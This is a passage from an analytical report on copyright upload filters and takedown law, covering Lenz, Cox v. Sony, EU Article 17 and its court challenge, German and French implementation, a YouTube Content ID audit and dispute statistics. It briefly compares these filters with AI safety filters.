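Lenz also argued that Universal had been wilfully blind, meaning it had suspected the truth and avoided finding out. According to the court staff's summary of *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a plaintiff can use that theory in principle, but Lenz hadn't shown that Universal had the necessary suspicion. One judge, dissenting in part, would have counted a misrepresentation as knowing whenever the sender is aware that it doesn't know whether its statement is true.

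On the dissenting judge's view, a company that sends a notice whenever its software finds a match would be liable if the notice turned out to be false, because the company knows that the software has not considered fair use. The majority's position on software is less clear. Its 2015 opinion suggested, without deciding, that computer programs might be an acceptable way to consider fair use, but the judges deleted that passage when they amended the opinion in 2016.

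The sums at stake also differ. Lenz had lost no income, and the court allowed her to seek nominal damages. A copyright owner can claim between $750 and $30,000 per infringed work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

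### Cox v. Sony

A safe harbour influences only firms that would be liable without it. On 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court greatly reduced that liability in a case against Cox, an internet provider.

In 2013 and 2014, record labels and their agents sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings. Ochoa reports that over those two years Cox cut off 32 customers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* describes the labels' evidence that a manager in charge of compliance had told his team to "F the DMCA". An appeals court had already found that Cox's policy was too weak to qualify for the safe harbour. A jury then awarded the labels $1 billion for about 10,000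 works.

All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve particular customers it knows are infringing is not enough. The labels objected that the safe harbours would then have no purpose. Thomas answered that the safe harbours are defences to liability and do not create liability.

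Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, because a notice about a household's connection doesn't show who in the house copied the song. But she would have kept liability possible for knowingly aiding infringement, and she wrote that the majority's rule consigned the safe harbour to "obsolescence". In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) say the majority opinion is easy to criticise, partly because it distorts the ordinary meaning of "intent", but they warn critics not to lose sight of the larger picture.

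Upload platforms will probably keep using notice and takedown, according to Ochoa, because copyright owners can still sue them on two other grounds that require no intent. A host may be directly liable for infringing copies on its own servers, and it may be vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement that it could have stopped. The hosting safe harbour protects against both. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could watch whether providers stop complying and, if they do, make some of the DMCA's conditions compulsory.

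Filters played a small part in older American case law on intent. In 2005 the Supreme Court held the file-sharing company Grokster liable, partly because it had not tried to develop filtering tools, though the Court said this failure would not have been enough by itself. The Court treated the missing filter as evidence of Grokster's intent and did not have to decide how good a filter should be.

The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for what users do with their models. The ruling does not decide whether a developer is negligent when a filter misses a request that leads to someone's death, because that claim would rest on a different body of law. Part of the Court's reasoning may not apply well to AI developers. Thomas relied on a 1984 case about video recorders, but Ochoa observes that a recorder's maker has no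 further dealings with the buyer after the sale, while a service provider can cut off a customer once it learns what he is doing.

### Article 17, paragraph by paragraph

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), usually called the EU Copyright Directive, treats a platform as using copyrighted works itself when it gives the public access to copies its users uploaded. The platform therefore needs permission from the copyright owners, and it cannot rely on the EU's older safe harbour for hosts. The rule covers commercial services that store, organise and promote large amounts of uploaded works, but not services such as non-profit encyclopaedias and online marketplaces.

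Since no platform can get a licence for everything, paragraph 4 lets a platform avoid liability if it proves three things. First, it must have made "best efforts" to obtain permission. Second, it must have made best efforts, judged by high industry standards of professional diligence, to keep specific works off the service where the owners have supplied the necessary information. Third, it must have removed infringing material quickly after a well-supported notice and made best efforts to stop the same work from being uploaded again.

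Paragraph 5 lists factors for judging those efforts under the principle of proportionality. They include the type, audience and size of the service, the type of works, and the availability and cost of suitable tools. The preamble adds that a court should consider whether the platform took the steps a diligent operator would have taken, given industry practice and the state of the art. This is close to the negligence standard, but the listed factors cover the platform's own costs and omit a major factor, the burden that wrong blocks place on users. Paragraph 6 relaxes the rules for services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million.

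Paragraph 7 protects users. Cooperation between platforms and copyright owners must not make non-infringing uploads unavailable. Every member state must also let users rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, which were previously optional for national legislatures.

Paragraph 8 rules out any general duty to monitor, which seems to conflict with filtering, because a filter has to compare every upload with its database. The EU's Court of Justice later interpreted the paragraph more narrowly, to mean that a platform need not block material if it would have to make an independent legal assessment to know that the material is unlawful.

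To deal with mistakes, paragraph 9 requires platforms to offer users a fast and effective complaint procedure, and it requires human review of every decision to block or remove content. Copyright owners must give reasons for their requests. Users can also take a dispute to an impartial out-of-court body or to a court.

### A duty of effort and a duty of result

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU distinguished between two duties in Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive. Paragraph 4 requires a platform to make best efforts to stop infringing uploads, so a platform that misses a pirated film may still have met its duty. Paragraph 7 "prescribes a specific result", namely that lawful uploads stay available. If paragraph 7 is read literally, a platform that blocks a lawful parody has broken the law, however careful it was.

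The difference determines what a platform should do when its software cannot tell infringing uploads from lawful ones. Suppose 100 uploads contain a minute of the same film. Sixty infringe and 40 are lawful criticism, but the filter detects only the match. Blocking all of them stops 60 infringements and violates paragraph 7 forty times. Allowing all of them lets 60 infringements through, but none of these is a breach by the platform if no reasonable tool could have separated the two groups. The platform should therefore leave the clips online and wait for notices from the copyright owner.

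Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, who gave the Court an independent, non-binding opinion in the case, drew the same conclusion. In his view, paragraph 4 essentially imposes liability for negligence, and the lawmakers considered false positives more serious than false negatives. This ranking is easier to accept for copyright than for dangerous information, because the owner of a film can usually have a missed clip removed the next day, but an AI developer cannot take back an answer that someone has already read.

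The duty of result is much weaker in enforcement than in the text. Poland complained that the directive contains no rule on what a platform owes a user whose lawful upload it has blocked. The Advocate General replied that national law must supply one, and that a platform which disregards users' rights should lose its protection under paragraph 4. The Court did not take up that suggestion. The directive makes platforms liable for infringing uploads they miss but leaves the consequences of wrong blocks to the member states. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, this imbalance leads to overblocking.

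### Poland's challenge

Poland had voted against the directive, and in May 2019 it asked the Court to annul Article 17 for violating freedom of expression. It argued that platforms could avoid liability only by checking every upload in advance with automatic filters, and that filters would inevitably block lawful speech.

The Court agreed with much of this. It found that platforms have to check uploads before publication once copyright owners have supplied the information, and that on a large service only software can do it. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. The Court rejected the institutions' argument that the platforms themselves were responsible for any restriction of speech. The restriction follows directly from the liability that the legislature created, so the legislature had to justify that restriction and provide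 safeguards.

The Court repeated a test for filters from a 2012 case about a social network. A filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content, and so could block lawful communications.

In April 2022 the Court dismissed Poland's action against Article 17 because of the article's safeguards. It relied on the ban on blocking lawful uploads, the compulsory exceptions for parody and similar uses, and the rule that a platform must keep a work off its service only after the owner has supplied information about it. It also relied on the ban on general monitoring, the complaint procedures, and the Commission's duty to consult all sides and issue guidance.

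The parties disagreed about whether the complaint procedure was enough to protect lawful uploads. France and Spain argued that platforms could block every match at upload and restore the lawful ones when users complained. The EU institutions argued that platforms must respect lawful uses when filtering. The Court of Justice of the EU sided in substance with the institutions. It read the directive as excluding measures that block lawful content at upload and treated complaints as an additional protection when a platform blocks something by mistake.

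The Advocate General explained that complaints alone would not be enough, because many users don't know whether their use is lawful and will never complain. Even if an appeal procedure eventually corrects every error that reaches it, the correction may come too late for the user, since a parody of a current scandal has little value a month later.

### What the judges left open

The Court did not explain how well a filter must perform to distinguish "adequately". It did not set an error rate, prescribe a test or decide who should do the testing. It accepted that the law may leave the choice of measures to platforms, because technology changes and services differ. It also did not rule on national laws or on the filters that platforms use.

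The Advocate General thought that European case law allows some overblocking when this is necessary to protect copyright effectively, but that nobody can demand zero risk of infringement if this would block a significant amount of lawful content. In his view, a filter that produces a "negligible number" of false positives would not automatically violate paragraph 7, although the error rate should be as low as possible. He also thought that platforms should not use the available technology on types of work that it cannot filter without a significant rate of false positives.

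He also proposed a way to set the threshold. Platforms may automatically block manifest infringements, such as complete copies or copies with trivial changes, and require the user to show that the upload is lawful. Platforms should leave ambiguous material online, including short extracts in longer videos and works that transform the original. The filter would separate the two groups partly by how much of a work it finds in the upload. Users could flag an upload as lawful to get a manual check. He argued that public authorities should supervise these settings because neither platforms nor copyright owners should choose them alone and in secret.

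"Negligible" is hard to define, however. On a large platform even a tiny wrong-block rate means many wrong blocks, and the choice of denominator matters even more. Suppose that 2,000 of a million lawful uploads are parodies or quotations that reproduce a protected work, and that the filter blocks all 2,000 and nothing else. Its wrong-block rate is only 0.2%, even though it blocks every one of these parodies and quotations. Such a filter would plainly be unacceptable under the Advocate General's reasoning, since he objected above all to the systematic blocking of lawful uses. Applying his reasoning would therefore mean measuring the error rate on uploads that are hard to classify, because a filter can score well on holiday videos without being able to distinguish lawful copying from infringement.

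Another open question is whether platforms may block uploads more readily to protect valuable works. In June 2021 the Commission published guidance that lets copyright owners "earmark" works whose unauthorised upload could cause them significant economic harm, and platforms must then take particular care over those works. The Advocate General objected that if this meant blocking uploads merely because an owner claimed to be at risk, it would contradict his whole analysis. The Court did not address the issue. Earmarking makes some sense, because a leak of an unreleased film does more economic harm than another copy of an old one and so justifies more wrong blocks. But owners who can earmark works without proving the risk have no reason to limit how many they earmark.

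### Germany's numbers and France's copy

Member states had to turn Article 17 into national law. Germany's Copyright Service Provider Act, in force since August 2021, translates the ban on blocking lawful uploads into rules that software can follow. It presumes that certain uploads are lawful, and automatic filters must let those through.

To qualify, an upload must use less than half of another person's work and combine it with other material, although a picture may appear whole. The use must also be either minor or flagged by the user as legally permitted. It counts as minor if it earns the user no more than insignificant income and stays within these limits:

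| Type of work | Maximum for a minor use |
|---|---|
| Film or video | 15 seconds |
| Sound recording | 15 seconds |
| Text | 160 characters |
| Photograph or graphic | 125 kilobytes |

A critic who shows thirty seconds of a film is over the limit. If the filter finds the match while she is uploading, the platform has to tell her and let her flag the clip as a permitted use, such as a quotation. The clip then goes online and normally stays up during any dispute. The platform informs the copyright owner, who can complain, and the platform must decide any complaint within a week. Until it decides, the platform is not liable for the clip, but it owes the owner a fee for uses presumed lawful.

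Rightsholders keep some faster remedies. A trusted rightsholder can have an upload blocked immediately if a person has checked it and the rightsholder declares that the presumption is wrong and that the upload seriously harms the work's commercial exploitation. Rightsholders can also exclude films and live sports broadcasts from the presumption until the first showing ends.

Germany is also stricter than the United States about false claims. Someone who demands the blocking of a work that belongs to another person, or to nobody, must pay for the damage even if the mistake was only negligent, whereas under *Lenz* an honest but careless claimant pays nothing. In Germany, users who repeatedly flag uploads wrongly can also lose the ability to flag.

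Germany's numerical limits are crude. A 14-second clip may contain the only goal of a football match, while a lawful parody that needs most of a song gets no presumption. Whether a quotation is lawful depends on the user's purpose, so the length of an extract cannot settle the question, as the Advocate General conceded when he discussed thresholds in general. He wanted thresholds only to identify cases where an exception is reasonably conceivable. Germany's limits serve that purpose, since they determine what happens before anyone has examined the upload, and the owner can still prove infringement afterwards. They are also easy to audit, because an inspector can combine a 14-second extract with other material, upload it and see whether the platform blocks it.

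France mainly copied the directive, in an ordinance of May 2021. French law sets no limits in seconds or characters and contains no presumption for short extracts. A user whose lawful clip is blocked or removed has to complain to the platform and then, if necessary, go to the regulator or a court. France took the same position in the Polish case, but the Court did not accept it. French courts must now interpret the copied text in line with the judgment, but neither the text nor the judgment gives a figure that an engineer could program into a filter for France.

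### The case for each side, and the 2026 review

Copyright owners have a serious argument for blocking at upload, because a new film can spread so quickly that removal after a notice comes too late. France and Spain told the Court that the harm would be irreparable. The Court partly agreed, finding that a system based only on licences and notices would restrict speech less but would not protect copyright as effectively. France added that film companies often tolerate extracts of several minutes in return for a share of the advertising revenue, so owners with a strict legal right may not insist on strict blocking. The Advocate General replied that users' rights should not depend on the owners' goodwill.

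Critics answer that delay does just as irreparable harm to speech, and that the directive gives platforms stronger reasons to avoid misses than to avoid wrong blocks. They also complain that the law differs too much between countries. The European Pirates' *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026) argues that the promised harmonisation is incomplete. The party demands that blocking live streams require a judge's prior approval, with time limits and real accountability for overblocking. It cites Italy's Piracy Shield, an anti-piracy blocking system, as evidence of what happens without these safeguards.

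The European Commission has begun to examine how the directive works. An earlier staff paper had put off any overall assessment of Article 17 until at least June 2026, and noted that some member states had not fully adopted the directive by June 2024. At an event reported by COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, Commission official Sabina Tsakova said the evaluation would gather evidence on how the rules work in practice rather than on whether member states comply with them.

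The European Commission opened the call for evidence on 18 May (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). In it, the Commission also asked about possible targeted changes to copyright law. Szczepanski's *Copyright* (2026) reports that the Commission would rather address matters such as generative AI and live piracy in a separate initiative than reopen the hard-fought 2019 text. Initiative Urheberrecht, the German creators' federation, expects the Commission to propose that initiative in the first quarter of 2027.

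## What test uploads and samples of takedown notices found

The Court of Justice requires filters to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. To test this, researchers need a set of items and must know, independently of the filter, how it should treat each one. Some upload files whose legal status they already know and watch what the platform does. Others collect real takedown notices and judge them by hand.

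The early upload tests were small. Copyright Evidence Wiki's *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)* summarises an experiment on Israeli websites, in which a quarter of the video-sharing sites and a tenth of the image-sharing sites filtered files at upload. Some sites also removed lawful files when the researchers sent a complaint. In 2018 a music professor named Kaiser opened a YouTube account to test Content ID with copyright-free classical recordings. He soon received claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*. A test like his proves that a certain kind of error happens, but a handful of recordings is too few to estimate how often.

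### The Content ID audit

Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, did the same thing on a large scale. They uploaded 15,740 videos to YouTube, each a blank screen with music. They kept the videos private, but Content ID scanned them anyway. For every claim, they recorded the claimant, the right asserted, the countries covered and what the claimant wanted done with the video. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2026, so its figures may change. Its two main error rates match those in *Out of Tune?* by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, a public conference abstract from 2025.

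One sample contained 30-second Spotify previews of 4,000 commercial recordings. The researchers drew them from about 900,000 tracks in more than 6,000 genres, so the sample includes a lot of obscure music. Copyright protects every recording, so a filter that enforced every right would claim all 4,000 videos.

Another sample contained 790 recordings of classical compositions that were out of copyright. The recordings carried Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them on certain conditions. YouTube's rules bar claims on recordings with such licences, so there should have been no claims.

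| | Protected recordings | Recordings nobody may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Videos uploaded | 4,000 | 790 |
| Videos with at least one claim | 2,186 (54.65%) | 359 (45.4%) |
| Claims in total | 2,186 | 417 |
| Claims that named the right work | 2,141 (97.9%) | 386 (92.6%) |
| Claims that blocked the video | 109 (5.0%) | 11 (2.6%) |

Content ID's claims nearly always named the right work, but the system missed 45% of the protected recordings and claimed 45% of those it should have left alone. Arnórsson and colleagues therefore distinguish matching accuracy, the share of claims that name the right work, from enforcement accuracy, which is how well the system claims what it should and leaves the rest alone. The software needs only a reference to match a song, but correct enforcement also depends on whether the claimant owns the music and in which countries it is still under copyright, and a fingerprint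 contains none of this information.

Although 45% of videos were wrongly claimed, at most 1.4% of the 790 videos were wrongly blocked, because only 11 of the 417 wrong claims blocked a video in any country. Citing the 45% as evidence of overblocking therefore exaggerates it more than thirtyfold. In 402 of the wrong claims, the claimant chose to run advertisements on the video, and in four it only collected statistics. The usual harm was that advertising money would have gone to someone with no right to it.

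### Why Content ID claimed music that nobody may claim

Of the 417 wrong claims, 295 asserted rights in a recording, and all 295 identified the wrong recording. For example, the software might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's recording from 2010. The 92.6% in the table includes such claims as correct because they identify the right composition. But the owner of the 2010 recording has no rights in the older one, so the match is an error. Arnórsson and colleagues conclude that the main constraints on Content ID are not technological. Their evidence supports this much better for pop music than for classical music, where many artists record the same compositions.

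The other 122 claims asserted rights in the composition, and the main problem with them was bad data. In 78 of them, the composition details described a different work from the one in the entry's title. One entry attributed a piece by Haydn to Bartók, who was born more than seventy years after Haydn died. Rightsholders enter their own ownership details, and YouTube does not ask them when the copyright expires, so a claim can remain after the copyright has expired until the rightsholder withdraws it or a user disputes it.

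A single claimant appears in 81 of the 417 claims, twice as many as the next. Arnórsson and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with "copyfraud", the false assertion of copyright in works that are free to use. The 2025 abstract goes further and attributes the wrong claims to copyright trolls. The published counts support this only in part, since four out of five claims did not involve that claimant, and a wrong composer's name can come from carelessness as well as fraud. If many owners each make a few mistakes, a careful platform needs better data checks for everyone. If a few owners make most of the mistakes, it should verify their rights and remove any who can't prove them.

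### Why it missed protected music

Content ID claimed about 90% of recordings from the three major record labels, which supply their references to it directly, and about 51% of all other recordings. The most popular recordings were more likely to be claimed than the least popular, by 67 percentage points for independent labels and about 25 for the majors.

Independent musicians usually have to go through a distributor to use Content ID. One distributor, DistroKid, charges $4.95 a year for each single and keeps 20% of the advertising revenue that Content ID collects. The owner of a song that earns a few cents a year would lose money at that price. Other owners may have wanted to join but failed to qualify, or may never have heard of Content ID.

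Recognition failures explain few of the misses. Arnórsson and colleagues looked at experiments that Google engineers published in 2007, in which similar software recognised about 90% of music even from short or degraded clips. Allowing for that failure rate raises the share of correctly claimed recordings from about 54% to at most 59.5%. The remaining misses probably come from missing references and from owners who chose not to claim. The researchers inferred this because YouTube doesn't show outsiders whether it holds a reference for a given song.

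Many of these misses would therefore not count as a lack of care under Article 17, which excuses a platform if the owner has not supplied the necessary information. Musicians have little reason to blame the filter for missing a song they never tried to register, but more reason to complain if YouTube turned them away. The audit provides no way to count how many fall into each group.

The miss rate also depends on what the researchers uploaded. Major labels released only about 8% of the tracks in the sample, but they have a much larger share of the music people play. If, say, 60% of the music in real uploads came from major labels, and Content ID caught major-label and other tracks at the same rates as in the test, it would miss about 26% of the music instead of 45%. A regulator who asked only for the overall miss rate could get either figure from the same filter, and neither would show that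 small labels get much less protection than large ones.

### Copyright that has expired in one country

A further test checked whether Content ID limits claims to countries where a work is protected. It used a sample of 630 compositions by 22 composers of the early twentieth century, all still protected in the European Union but only some protected in the United States. Shostakovich's works, for example, stay protected in the EU until 2045. His Fifth Symphony, published in 1939, is also protected in the United States, but his First, published in 1927, is free to use there, so a correct claim on it would exclude the United States.

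Where the American copyright had expired, 49% of the claims (315 of 641) still covered the United States, compared with 62% (654 of 1,055) where it was still running. Part of that difference comes from the composers, since some publishers claim more widely than others. Among works by the same composer, the difference shrinks to between 6 and 10 percentage points. Owners seem to choose the countries once for a composer or a whole catalogue rather than for each piece.

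American copyright terms for old music are hard to work out, since they can depend on where a work first appeared and whether anyone renewed the registration. YouTube could cite this difficulty in reply, but the researchers approximated the terms with three methods: the publication year, the notes in a public archive of scores, and OpenAI's GPT-5 with web search. The methods disagreed about only 25 of the 626 compositions that at least two could classify. GPT-5 cost less than 50 cents per composition.

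This is the kind of specific precaution the Hand formula requires. A 50-cent check could correct a claim that would otherwise apply to every video using the piece. The check would sometimes be wrong, so it would be best used to send doubtful entries back to the owner for proof. YouTube could also ask for an expiry date.

### What the audit left out, and the older studies of parody

The Advocate General's reasoning implies that filters should be tested on uploads that are hard to classify. The classical sample covers one kind, lawful recordings that resemble a reference. Most lawful uploads don't resemble any reference, so the sample's 45% claim rate is weak evidence of how often Content ID claims lawful uploads in general. The audit also can't be used to calculate Content ID's precision, the share of its claims that are correct. Of the 2,545 videos with claims, 86% were protected, but that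 figure depends on how many recordings of each kind the researchers uploaded, which was 4,000 protected and only 790 others.

The audit also covers only music and contains no quotations, reviews or parodies, so it provides no evidence on the uses that worried the Court of Justice most. The available evidence on parodies is older and weaker.

In January 2012 researchers collected 1,839 amateur music parodies from YouTube for a British consultation on whether to allow parody without permission. *This Video is Unavailable* (Erickson and Kretschmer, 2018) later examined which had disappeared. The musical genre and the production values of the parody predicted removal, but the popularity of the original song didn't. Nor did the risk of damage to an artist's reputation, although copyright owners often say they object to parodies for that reason.

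In *Automated anti-piracy systems*, Jacques and Garstka (2019) followed the same collection until December 2016, when 59.2% of it was still available. They attribute 83.4% of the losses to Content ID and the rest to takedown notices, which would mean the filter removed about a third of the collection in under five years. They contrast this with an earlier finding that only about 5% of the videos were alleged infringements.

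A third is a high figure, but it is not a wrong-block rate either. The two causes add up to 100%, so they omit people who deleted their own videos or closed their accounts, as some surely did over nearly five years. A parody can also infringe copyright, particularly in a country without a parody exception, such as Britain in 2012. The study shows that a great deal of amateur parody disappeared and gives reason to suspect the filter, but a court would need someone to judge the individual videos.

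### Takedown notices judged by hand

The largest study that judged individual cases concerns takedown notices. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, used Lumen, an archive to which some companies voluntarily send the notices they receive. Between May and October 2013, it collected more than 108 million removal requests. The researchers drew 1,826 of these at random. For each one, they and a team of law students compared the work the sender claimed to own with the material the sender wanted removed.

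The study found 28.4% of the takedown requests questionable. About one in 25 was plainly mistaken because it targeted material that didn't match the copyrighted work. For example, one request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted the film *House of Usher*. Roughly 15% raised doubts about whether they had properly identified the work or the allegedly infringing material, and one in 14 raised a question of fair use.

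"Questionable" therefore covers much more than "wrong". Over two-thirds of the requests concerned sites for finding pirated files, and a vague notice about such a site may well concern a pirated film. But in 26% of cases the page had gone or the researchers couldn't examine the material, and they treated the request as valid unless something else was wrong with it. Google had also withheld some of the notices it had refused. The true share of bad requests could be higher or lower than 28.4%, though it is very unlikely to be below the 4% that were plainly mistaken.

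A sample of 1,826 gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, but only for the notices in the archive. Nearly all of them were requests for Google to remove search results, and Google did not contribute notices about YouTube. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright* objects that the press wrongly applied the result to all takedown requests. The objection is sound, and Urban and colleagues also warn against extending their results to all notices. Google helped to pay for the research. The researchers say Google had no influence on their methods or results.

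Urban and colleagues also reviewed 1,732 takedown requests about Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses. They found 70.2% questionable, but one person had sent more than half of the requests, all of them likely invalid. Without her requests, the figure falls to 36.8%. One prolific sender can skew the overall rate, so a regulator who wants to reduce errors should ask for figures by sender.

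Automation isn't the only cause of bad notices. An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter examined 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, when people still wrote most notices individually, and found serious doubts about the copyright claim in 31% of them. The two percentages don't show a trend, because the later study used different coding rules.

Some senders weren't complaining about copying. The IPKat's *TILTing perspectives 2017* (2017) reports a talk by Sharon Bar-Ziv on Israeli copyright enforcement, based on research with Niva Elkin-Koren. They coded a large set of removal requests sent to Google's search engine and published the results in 2018. Most of the requests objected to content as inaccurate, defamatory or misleading. Better matching software would not have prevented these requests, because the senders were using a copyright procedure for another purpose.

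All these notices and parodies date from before Article 17, and most from before 2014. They are good evidence that both people and machines make many doubtful claims when mistakes carry little penalty, but they can't show how often today's filters are wrong.

### What a platform's own records miss

A platform knows which uploads it claimed and which users complained, but it usually doesn't know which infringing uploads it missed, since those look like any other video in its records. The researchers could identify the 1,814 protected recordings that Content ID missed only because they knew what they had uploaded. A platform also usually doesn't know which undisputed claims were wrong. YouTube's users disputed about 0.5% of claims in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many of the rest were correct.

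A platform's account of what it removed can be misleading. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (2024) describes a study of 83,676 videos that compared YouTube's stated reasons for removals. Many notices gave an unknown reason or said the uploader's account was gone. The researchers argue that copyright was often behind these removals too, and conclude that YouTube heavily under-reports copyright removals. Their conclusion is partly an inference, since people also close accounts for other reasons, but the study shows how much removal statistics depend on the labels the company chooses.

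The Content ID audit needed YouTube's cooperation. YouTube raised its limit on automated uploads through its programme for researchers, which made thousands of tests practical. Its system also shows uploaders who has claimed a video, for which countries and with what consequence, and when a scan has finished. The researchers could therefore be sure that an unclaimed video had passed the filter and was not still waiting for a scan. But YouTube did not give them the reference files or a list of the owners with access to Content ID, so they could not tell whether the filter had failed to recognise the music or had no reference file for it.

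To test an AI safety filter in the same way, outsiders would have to send it thousands of requests, many of them apparently dangerous. They would need to know which layer had blocked a request and under which rule, and have assurance that the developer would not close their accounts halfway through. Unless a law gives auditors that access, the developer decides whether they get it.

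## What platform records and user appeals show

Outsiders who can't test a filter have to rely on what its owner publishes. Platforms now publish a great deal, partly because EU law requires it. Most of it is counts, such as how many items a filter stopped and how many users objected. These counts don't measure accuracy, though readers can easily mistake them for measures of it.

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives YouTube's latest totals. Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, on behalf of 4,454 rightsholders. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. This removed about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. That percentage depends on what YouTube counts as winning and on who bothers to object, though someone defending Content ID could present it as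 the system's error rate.

### How an uploader contests a claim

YouTube warns uploaders of a likely copyright claim during the upload. An uploader who thinks the claim is wrong can file a dispute, which goes to the claimant. The claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, and if it does neither, the claim lapses. YouTube does not judge the dispute, because it believes it cannot determine who owns a work or whether the uploader has a licence.

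If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The appeal also goes to the claimant, who has seven days to release the claim or file a formal removal request under the DMCA. Otherwise, the claim lapses. Since September 2022, eligible uploaders have been able to skip the first step and appeal immediately if the claim blocks their video.

A removal request can lead to a copyright strike, which penalizes the whole channel, and YouTube can close an account that collects too many strikes. A claim alone does not lead to a strike and usually doesn't affect the channel, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. But the claimant can turn a claim into a removal request at any time. If the uploader appeals, the claimant can request removal immediately or schedule it for seven days later. During those seven days, the uploader can avoid the strike by deleting the video or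 by cancelling the appeal and leaving the claim in place.

After a removal, the uploader can send a counter-notice. YouTube checks that it is complete and explains the uploader's right to use the material, then forwards it to the claimant. YouTube restores the video unless the claimant shows within 10 business days that it has gone to court. Until this point, only the claimant has judged whether the claim was right. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached this stage, and fewer than 1% of them led to a lawsuit.

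The process takes about seven weeks if the claimant uses all the time it has at each step, even if the uploader always replies the same day. Arnórsson and colleagues note that YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue during the dispute and then pays it to the winner. This protects the uploader's income, but viewers still can't watch a removed video while the claimant decides whether to sue.

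YouTube's figures for claims made in the second half of 2023 show how many people drop out along the way:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Claims disputed | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes won by the uploader | 2,775,188 |
| Disputes lost by the uploader | 1,405,147 |
| Lost disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 |
| Blocks taken straight to appeal | 94,343 |
| Appeals won by the uploader | 97,175 |
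| Appeals lost: uploader cancelled or deleted the video | 68,347 |
| Appeals lost: claimant had the video removed | 13,486 |
| Counter-notices sent after those removals | 2,996 |

About 94% of the uploaders who lost a dispute gave up. Those who appealed, including those who went straight to appeal, won 54% of the time, and in 2025 uploaders who challenged a rejected dispute won 75% of the time. The people who persist probably have the strongest cases, so these rates don't show that most of the others were right too. But a claimant's initial rejection of a dispute is poor evidence that its claim was valid.

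### Why 0.35% is not the error rate

Some of the 8.7 million claims that uploaders defeated may have been correct. YouTube counts a dispute as won when the claimant fails to answer, and a rightsholder who is owed a few cents has little reason to answer. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a study by Berkowitz (2023) of 29 disputed claims, in which claimants released eight and let the other 21 expire. The sample is too small to establish what is typical, but it raises the possibility that most successful disputes succeed because the claimant doesn't respond. Some incorrect claims also survive, because the claimant decides whether to reject the dispute.

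More than 99% of claims went undisputed, and these are a much larger source of uncertainty. Many uploaders accept a claim because it is correct. Others don't know that the law permits their use, or have nothing to gain by objecting. Rightsholders chose to monetise over 90% of claims in 2025, and a father who posts a birthday video for his relatives has little reason to dispute a claim on income he never expected.

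Suppose all 8.7 million defeated claims were wrong. If every wronged uploader had disputed and won, the error rate would be 0.35%. If only one in ten had done so, there would have been 87 million wrong claims, or 3.5% of the total. If one in a hundred had, there would have been about 870 million, or 35%. YouTube's totals are compatible with all three rates because they do not count the wronged uploaders who did not dispute.

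In the test uploads described earlier, Content ID claimed 45% of the classical recordings that nobody may claim. This is consistent with the 0.35%, which is a share of all the claims Content ID made, while the 45% is a share of the recordings it should have left alone. Suppose people upload a million such recordings a year, and Content ID wrongly claims 454,000 of them. Even if all those uploaders disputed the claims and won, the share of claims that uploaders defeat would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. A filter can therefore wrongly flag a large share of one group of lawful uploads with hardly any effect on the company's overall figure.

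People also object more when an error harms them more. Besides Content ID, YouTube has a public web form that any copyright owner can use to request a removal. In 2025, uploaders sent counter-notices against 9.9% of those removals, almost 20 times the dispute rate for Content ID. YouTube attributes the difference to abuse of a tool that is open to everyone, and its reviewers judged more than 6% of the form's requests to be likely false claims of ownership. But uploaders also have more reason to object to a removal, because losing a video is worse than losing its advertising revenue.

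Not every counter-notice reveals an error, either. YouTube forwarded only 21% of the counter-notices it received for removals in the second half of 2023 and rejected 76%. It rejects those that lack legally required details or give no valid reason. A typical invalid reason is that the uploader credited the copyright owner.

### Recourse or fear

YouTube treated the low dispute rate as good news in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the December 2021 post that accompanied its first copyright report. Its report for 2023 adds that the process offers "real recourse" when disputes do occur, since uploaders win most of them.

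In response to the 2021 report, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, said that many creators don't dare to object. They fear that a dispute will lead to a removal request, then a strike, and finally the loss of a channel they cannot replace, because no other site has YouTube's audience. One music reviewer told EFF that he accepts every claim, even though he loses most or all of the direct income from his videos, because the alternative is months of fighting. Creators also complained that YouTube takes much longer than its own 30-day limit.

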